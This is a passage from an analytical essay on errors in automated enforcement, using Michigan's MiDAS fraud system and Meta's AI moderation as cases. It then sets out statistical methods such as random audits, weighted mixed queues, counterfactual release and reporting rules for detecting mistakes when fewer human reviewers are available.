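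That October, a computer system called MiDAS went live. Consultants had advised the agency to let the software recommend decisions and have an examiner review them, although an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval. The agency let MiDAS issue findings of fraud by itself. US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes how it worked:

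1. MiDAS compared a person's claim with the wages that employers had reported and looked for discrepancies.
2. If it found one, it sent a questionnaire. People had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper.
3. Failing to answer counted as intentional fraud, which the form did not mention. So did certain multiple-choice answers, even from people who said that they had not meant to give false information.
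4. MiDAS demanded the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount.
5. After 30 days without an appeal, the agency could seize tax refunds and then part of the person's wages.

Many of the discrepancies did not exist. Like Robodebt, MiDAS averaged people's income over time. Bridge Magazine describes the case of Kevin Grifka, an electrician who earned $9,407 early in 2014 before losing his job in February. According to a lawsuit, the software spread this over the 13 weeks of the quarter, so he appeared to earn about $724 a week while collecting benefits. The state accused him of fraud, demanded nearly $13,000 and seized his tax refund, but eventually gave the money back.

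Fraud findings rose from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014. Few people appealed, largely because of how the agency notified them. It often posted notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they were back at work, and the cases could concern benefits from years earlier. Many people learned of the accusation only after the deadline to appeal had passed. The agency told people in the notices that they had a right to appeal, but not that they could appeal late if they had a good reason.

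### What the re-review found

The agency switched off the automatic findings in August 2015. Under pressure from a member of Congress and a federal lawsuit, it then re-examined its fraud cases. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count:

| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Reversed |
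|---|---|---|
| Never appealed, decided by the computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Never appealed, started by the computer and referred to staff | 22,589 | 44% |
| Resolved through appeals | 4,955 | see below |

Altogether, the agency reversed about 44,100 findings, or 70% of those that nobody had appealed. The better-known figure of 93% comes from a first review in 2016, which covered 22,427 cases that the computer had decided (Associated Press, 2017). The final rate for computer-decided cases was lower, but it is based on almost twice as many cases.

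After a reversal, people who had been wrongly accused of fraud and penalized could still owe money. The agency said that in most cases they had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

Some reversals also gave people the benefit of the doubt. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 6,872 reversals of findings in which staff had been involved. In 72% of them, the original finding rested on averaging wages, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and many employers were reluctant to do so. A few of the people it cleared may therefore have committed fraud. Another 15% of the reversals rested on new information from the person accused.

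Findings that involved staff held up better than those the computer made alone, but this is weak evidence of how well people caught the computer's mistakes. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, and staff applied the same decision rules as the software. It is also unclear how much work staff did. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against one claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the log had the word "batch", which marks an automatic step, beside changes made within seconds of one another between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

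### What Michigan's appeals had shown

Appeals had already shown signs of the problem. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that, according to the state's Auditor General, judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest.

With the re-review, it becomes possible to estimate something that an operator normally can't observe, which is how often wrongly accused people appealed. Suppose that the 92% applies to all 4,955 resolved appeals and that those findings were wrong. The appeals then concerned about 4,560 wrong findings and 400 right ones, and the totals are:

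wrong findings appealed = 4,560 ÷ (4,560 + 44,100) = 9.4%

right findings appealed = 400 ÷ (400 + 18,700) = 2.1%

These rates happen to be almost exactly the 10% and 2% in the running example. Wrongly accused people were more than four times as likely to appeal as the others, so Shavell's sorting worked here. But more than 90% of the wrongly accused did not appeal, even though the state was demanding thousands of dollars from many of them.

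By this estimate, about 72% of all findings were wrong. The overturn rate of 92% was therefore too high as a measure of error, and the reversal share of 6.7% (4,560 of 67,700 findings) was far too low.

The 92% calls for some caution because judges can reject a finding without deciding that it was mistaken. In one case from before MiDAS, a judge threw out the penalties because the agency sent no one to the hearing, but still ordered the claimant to repay almost $3,000. If understaffing led to more cases like this, some reversals resulted from the agency's absence. But even if all 4,955 appeals had succeeded on their merits, they would have corrected only about a tenth of the wrong findings.

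Appeals were also slow to reveal the problem. The backlog, which included other disputes about benefits, peaked at more than 26,000 appeals in April 2015, a year and a half after the automatic findings began. Managers may not have seen the 8% rate as a sign of something new, because judges sided with the agency in only 21% of its other cases.

The agency's director turned off the automatic findings because staff told her the system was finding fraud too often, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. An agency lawyer testified that he had earlier advised against the decision rules for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". In November 2015, the US Department of Labor formally found that the automatic findings broke federal rules.

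Correcting the errors took much longer than switching the system off. The agency finished its review two years later and was refunding $20.8 million. It had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people (WKAR, 2017). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a court approved a separate $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024.

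### Meta's AI-first enforcement

Meta's current shift differs from both earlier cases because the company says it is replacing reviewers with a better system. In March 2026 it announced that more advanced AI would take over a larger part of enforcement, one area at a time. Meta says it compares each AI system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only after it consistently outperforms existing methods.

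In early results, a system for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, all of which review teams had missed. The new systems also cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the earlier ones handled about 80 languages. If these results hold up in general use, fewer people will need to appeal. In 2020, by contrast, YouTube relied on software that it knew was less accurate than its reviewers.

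Meta's statement also promises that people will make the final decision when someone appeals the loss of an account. The volume of appeals does not rule this out. In the first half of 2025, Facebook terminated 108.7 million accounts in the EU and received about 3.8 million appeals against those terminations. If each appeal took five minutes, about 320 full-time reviewers could decide them all.

Users' accounts of the process appear to conflict with the promise. Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts in September 2026. Within minutes of her appeal, Meta told her that the case was closed and she could not appeal again, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News. After that she could reach only chatbots. A person could have rejected the appeal that quickly only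 if a reviewer was available almost immediately.

In other cases, Meta restored accounts after journalists asked about them. CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts* describes a young woman who used Instagram to show her dogs. Meta accused her of child sexual exploitation and banned her, and told her family "We got this wrong" only after reporters stepped in. WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook?* reports that two other Maryland women who faced similar accusations also recovered their accounts after reporters stepped in. The Oversight Board has also raised "due process concerns" about how Meta disables accounts, as quoted in Bell (2026), *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*.

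Some of these bans involve facts that better software might also have lacked. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York and lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. The system may have judged the material correctly and still punished the wrong person. Rodney sent identity documents and contacted Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until The New York Times intervened.

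None of this shows that the new AI makes more mistakes than people did. Meta attributed the five bans the newspaper asked about to its older tools. Journalists also choose the most sympathetic cases, and an innocent person with a good story is more likely to reach them than a spammer is.

The complaints are better evidence about the appeals than about the original bans. If Meta restores an account and admits a mistake after a reporter calls, its ordinary process failed to correct that mistake, whichever tool made it. Constantin reports that Meta laid off thousands of employees a few months after its announcement, including people who judged violations and handled appeals.

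Meta's precision figures can't settle the matter, because they don't cover account bans.

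## How to keep finding errors with fewer reviewers

Each month in the running example, people file 24,000 appeals and the remaining reviewers can decide 6,000 cases. Reviewing only the most promising appeals would correct the most mistakes, but the operator would learn little about mistakes that its ranking misses or that nobody appeals. Some of the 6,000 reviews therefore have to be used for measurement.

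### Random audits

A random audit covers users who never appeal, but it needs a complete list of actions, copies of the removed material and people who know the rules well. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self Exam* (2024) repeats the advice, from one of the Board's first decisions, that Meta should continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals, reverse the mistakes and learn from them.

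The cost depends on how small a change the operator wants to notice. To compare the error rate in two periods, it has to review about this many actions in each:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the error rates before and after the change. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons in which nothing changed (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power).

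| Rise in the error rate | Reviews per period | Reviews per period for 50 rules or languages |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 21,500 |
| 5% to 7% | 2,200 | 110,000 |
| 5% to 6% | 8,150 | 407,500 |

A monthly audit of 430 actions would use 7% of the reviewers' time, which seems manageable. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6% would take more time than the reviewers have. The required audit size barely depends on how many actions the system takes, so a small platform needs almost as large an audit as Facebook does.

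An operator that already knows its old error rate from years of audits needs fewer reviews. If the rules and the mix of cases have stayed the same, it needs about 185 reviews in the new period to detect a rise from 5% to 10%, or about 3,900 to detect a rise from 5% to 6%.

Reporting separate results for each language requires labeling many more actions. Meta labels samples in multiple languages to make its global precision figure representative, but a globally representative sample can still contain very little Slovenian. If one action in 1,000 involved Slovenian content, an audit of 8,150 actions would include about eight of them.

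Comparing 50 languages at once also makes false alarms likely. With independent comparisons at 5% significance, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92% even if nothing has changed. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 940 reviews per language instead of 430, or 47,000 in total, which is almost eight months of work for the reviewers in the example. An operator could instead audit two languages a month, but covering all 50 would take more than two years.

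Sampling more heavily where errors are likely makes an audit more efficient. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest does this to estimate the share of views that go to violating content. Pinterest favours items that many people saw and that a safety model gave a high risk score. It then weights each item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so an item with a 1-in-1,000 chance stands for 1,000 items. For the same number of labels, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples that favoured only widely seen items. An audit of removals could similarly favour posts that scored just above the threshold.

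Relying too heavily on the risk score can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate use of the score made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Very aggressive use made the interval almost three times as wide as it was under moderate use, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

Even a well-designed audit will miss rare faults. If a mistaken bank entry removes 20 copies of a picture a month, an audit of 430 out of a million actions has less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Brief faults are also hard to detect. A bug that doubled the error rate for three days would raise the quarter's rate from 5% to only about 5.2%, and noticing that increase would take roughly 300,000 reviews a quarter.

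A larger sample doesn't reveal errors that the auditors share. If 10,000 of the 50,000 wrong actions result from a rule that the auditors also misread, they will estimate the error rate at about 4%, however many cases they check. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a more varied group of evaluators, deliberately difficult test cases and regularly refreshed test sets. They expect these measures to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

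Auditors can also change how they judge cases. In late 2025, Meta's estimate of the share of Instagram views that were of adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the sample. To detect such shifts, an operator can add old cases with settled answers to the auditors' queue, a method that TSPA calls reverse quality sampling. The old cases must look like ordinary ones, and they might not resemble the mistakes the system makes now.

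### Mixed queues

In a mixed queue, reviewers take some appeals in order of priority and others at random. Suppose the operator ranks appeals by how much harm a wrong action would do and how likely the appeal is to succeed. Reviewers decide the top 4,800 and draw 1,200 at random from the other 19,200. Each of those 19,200 has a 1-in-16 chance of review, so each one drawn counts as 16 appeals.

| Appeals | Filed | Reviewed | Reversed | Weight | Estimated reversals if all were reviewed |
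|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 4,800 | 4,800 | 2,860 | 1 | 2,860 |
| All others | 19,200 | 1,200 | 95 | 16 | 1,520 |
| Total | 24,000 | 6,000 | 2,955 | | 4,380 |

The weighted overturn rate is 4,380 ÷ 24,000, or 18%, the same as when reviewers could decide every appeal. Without the weights it would be 49%, mostly because the ranking favors appeals that are likely to succeed. The estimate is accurate to within about 1.2 percentage points, slightly worse than if reviewers had drawn all 6,000 appeals at random, but they reverse 2,955 decisions instead of 1,095.

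The random part also reveals faults that the ranking misses. If a new fault doubled the success rate of the lower-ranked appeals, reviewers would reverse about 190 of the 1,200 instead of 95, and the estimated overturn rate would rise to 25%. If they reviewed only the top 6,000 appeals, they would see little or none of this increase.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a similar problem. It audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and separately audits suspicious returns to collect money. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used data from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one system could do both.

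Auditing only the tax returns with the highest predicted underpayment produced substantially biased estimates of total underpayment. Choosing even a small share of returns at random greatly reduced the bias but was not guaranteed to remove it, because the estimates still relied on a predictive model. Henderson and colleagues therefore developed a method that gives each return a known chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. It removed the bias and found a comparable amount of unpaid tax, although its estimates varied more.

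Users whose appeals are picked at random have already asked for a review, so random selection doesn't burden them in the way critics say random tax audits burden honest taxpayers. It does disadvantage people whose stronger appeals would otherwise have taken those 1,200 places. Even a mixed queue that works well provides no information about people who don't appeal.

### Alerts on clusters of reversals

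Appeals can reveal a mistaken bank entry that an audit would almost certainly miss, because all the removals it causes share that entry. After the Colombian police cartoon case, the Oversight Board called for immediate reviews of such entries. But the reversals that would trigger these reviews arrive slowly when reviewers see only a quarter of appeals. In the earlier example, five reversals would take about ten months.

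The operator can shorten this delay by always reviewing the first five appeals against any bank entry. If 150 entries drew their first appeals each month, this would take at most 750 reviews for each month's new entries, or an eighth of capacity. The mistaken entry would again reach five reversals within about three months. When calculating the overturn rate, the operator should give these appeals a weight of one, since they were certain to be reviewed.

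Counting the appeals filed against each entry takes no reviewers, but it is easier to abuse than counting successful appeals. A surge in appeals should therefore move the item to the front of the review queue but not restore it automatically.

Even with these changes, cluster alerts will miss scattered misjudgments and faults in enforcement that nobody can appeal.

### Letting some flagged cases through

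When an operator blocks a payment, it can't find out whether the block was right, because no cardholder will dispute a payment that never went through, even if it was fraudulent. In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explained how the payment company Stripe dealt with this by letting through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked.

In the simplest version, 5% of the payments that the model flags go ahead anyway. In an invented example from Manapat, a model flags 100,000 of a million payments. Stripe lets 5,000 of these through, and 4,000 of those are fraudulent. The model's precision is therefore about 80%, which means about 20,000 of the flagged payments were genuine. Reviewers don't have to check the 5,000 payments, because cardholders report the fraud themselves, although this can take two months.

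The cost of releasing payments is the fraud it lets through. If the average payment were $50, those 4,000 frauds would cost $200,000. At a precision of 80%, a budget of $10,000 a month would cover 200 frauds among about 250 released payments, enough to estimate the precision to within five percentage points.

A better version releases more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. As in the mixed queue, the operator weights each released payment by the inverse of its chance of release. Manapat warned that these weights can make the estimates unstable. A payment with a 1-in-10,000 chance of release counts as 10,000 payments, and Stripe's estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day period it was measuring. Fraudsters also retry declined cards, so the operator should release or block a whole session together.

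Random release adds little for most removed posts, because the platform still has them and an auditor can judge them without showing them to anyone else. It is more useful when the platform can check a decision only by observing later behaviour, such as whether a suspected bot goes on to send spam.

Releasing blocked items to find errors is unacceptable when a wrong release could cause serious, irreversible harm. A payment company can reimburse a customer, but a platform can't adequately compensate a child whose abuse images have spread further. For suspected abuse images, terrorist material and credible threats, trained reviewers should examine a random sample while the material stays down.

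### AI sorting, checked by people

AI can read and rank all 24,000 appeals, leaving the decisions to people. This avoids some of the problems of letting AI decide appeals, but an AI that shares the first system's errors will rank valid appeals at the bottom, where few people will look. Meta already uses language models to take content out of its review queues when they indicate with high confidence that it breaks no rule, so reviewers can focus on more likely violations.

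Reviewers can check how well an AI sorts appeals by examining a modest sample. Suppose the AI rates 18,000 appeals as weak, and reviewers examine 300 of these at random without seeing the rating. If they find no valid appeals, the operator can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the 18,000, or 180 appeals, are valid. If they find nine, the estimate is 3%, or 540 valid appeals that the AI wrongly rated as weak. Reading those nine may also show why the AI misrated them.

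AI could also make large audits affordable. Pinterest uses a language model to label its daily samples, and Dobi and colleagues report that this costs about 95% less per label than human review. People check a random subset drawn with the same selection probabilities. These checks measure how often the model recognises a violation (*r*) and how often it wrongly labels an innocent item as one (*f*). The researchers then have a standard correction for the model's mistakes:

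true rate = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

The formula works for wrong actions too. If an AI auditor recognises 90% of wrong actions (*r*) but also labels 3% of right ones as wrong (*f*), its labels will give an error rate of 7.35% when the true rate is 5%. The correction gives (7.35% − 3%) ÷ (90% − 3%) = 5%. The operator has to keep checking *r* and *f*, because a new model version or a rule change can alter both.

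The correction is less reliable when violations are rare. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of innocent items as violations, about half of the items it labels as violations are innocent. When the measured rate rises suddenly, Pinterest's staff therefore rerun the labelling on the same sample and send the items that most affect the estimate to experts before accepting the rise as real.

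Pinterest also generates its labels with a model separate from its enforcement models, and it does not use those labels to act against anyone. This makes the measurement less likely to repeat the enforcement system's mistakes, though both could still misapply the rules in the same way. Meta has also begun using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content.

### Limits on automatic enforcement

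An operator can also limit how many automatic actions it takes, so that people can review the appeals that follow. A simple cap is

automatic actions ≤ reviews available for appeals ÷ appeal rate

With 6,000 reviews a month and an appeal rate of 2.4%, the system could take at most 250,000 actions a month instead of a million. If a fault raised the appeal rate to 4%, the cap would fall to 150,000, slowing enforcement while people investigated.

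Such a cap can be abused in two ways. Spammers could file thousands of appeals to halt enforcement, and the operator could raise the cap by making appeals harder to file. The operator could prevent the first by excluding accounts that appeal in bulk when it estimates the appeal rate. Preventing the second requires a random audit, because the appeal rate would make enforcement look safer than it is.

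A cap leaves more violations up. In the running example, users post 1,300,000 violating items a month. Even if 99% of the 250,000 remaining actions were right, the system would miss about 1,050,000 violations, three times as many as before. YouTube rejected this option in 2020 for the same reason.

Milder penalties avoid much of this harm. In 2020, for example, YouTube generally gave no strikes for videos removed without human review, except when it was highly confident that they broke the rules. YouTube also said that some unreviewed videos might not appear in search, on the homepage or in recommendations.

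Other operators could apply the same principle by letting software impose only penalties they can fully undo. Software could suspend an account while preserving its contents, or hold a payment for a few days, but a person would have to approve deleting the account or seizing the money. Under this rule, Michigan would have needed someone to examine each fraud finding before it took a person's tax refund or wages.

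Fewer people notice or contest milder penalties, so an operator that relies on these penalties needs clear notices and a larger random audit to make up for the lost appeals.

Meta's experience in 2025 suggests that modest limits on enforcement don't have to greatly increase exposure to violations. For less severe violations, Meta began to rely more on user reports before acting. Its enforcement actions, appeals and restorations all fell. The share of Facebook views that went to bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, or about one more view in 10,000. Meta attributed the rise to a spike in sharing that March. But Meta mainly cut back on its most error-prone enforcement, so this doesn't show that an operator could safely drop three quarters of its actions.

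For that reason, a cap makes the most sense for minor violations. An operator could leave spam or mild profanity up until a reviewer is free, but keep removing suspected child abuse material immediately and give the resulting appeals priority.

Better software also reduces the need for a cap. The share of Facebook views that went to adult nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credited the drop to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Facebook's overall precision was still around 91%, so the drop apparently did not depend on a large rise in mistakes.

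### Reporting rules

An operator that publishes only its reversals can appear to improve by granting fewer appeals. In the running example, cutting review capacity reduced monthly reversals from 4,380 to 1,095, which the operator could publicize as a 75% drop in confirmed mistakes.

To prevent this, regulators could require operators to publish actions, appealable actions, appeals received, appeals decided, the backlog and reversals together. Appeals that expired or that users withdrew need their own line, so that the numbers add up:

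backlog at the start + appeals received = appeals decided + appeals expired or withdrawn + backlog at the end

In the first month after the cut, the operator would have to report 24,000 appeals received, 6,000 decided and a backlog of 18,000. Anyone could then see why reversals had fallen. The same figures would expose several other ways of reducing reversals:

| What the operator does | Where it shows |
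|---|---|
| Leaves appeals undecided | The backlog grows |
| Closes old appeals without a review | Expired appeals rise |
| Refuses appeals under some rules | Appealable actions fall |
| Makes the appeal form hard to find | Appeals fall relative to appealable actions |
| Rejects more valid appeals | The overturn rate falls, but this could also mean that enforcement has improved |

The last of these needs an extra check, in which outside experts re-review a random sample of rejected appeals without knowing the outcome. In the original example, reviewers wrongly rejected 1,000 of the 5,000 valid appeals, so a sample of 200 rejected appeals would contain about 10 mistakes. If reviewers became half as likely to reverse any action, the same size sample would contain about 28 mistakes.

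Agarwal and colleagues propose similar but more detailed disclosures. An operator would publish separate figures for each combination of rule, market, language and period, and assign each reversal to the period when the original action was taken. It would also state whether its accuracy figure came from a random sample or appeals, or was merely asserted, and publish the target needed for the error-budget test. They consider most of the basic counts, though not the target, nearly obtainable under the EU's current reporting template.

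They also want someone outside the company to set in advance the audit's sample size, the confidence level and the standard for granting appeals. Otherwise, an operator could reduce the risk of an embarrassing result by auditing fewer cases. At an error rate of 5%, the margin of error is about one percentage point either way for an audit of 2,000 actions, and more than four for an audit of 100. The smaller audit would often fail to show that the operator had exceeded a 3% error budget.
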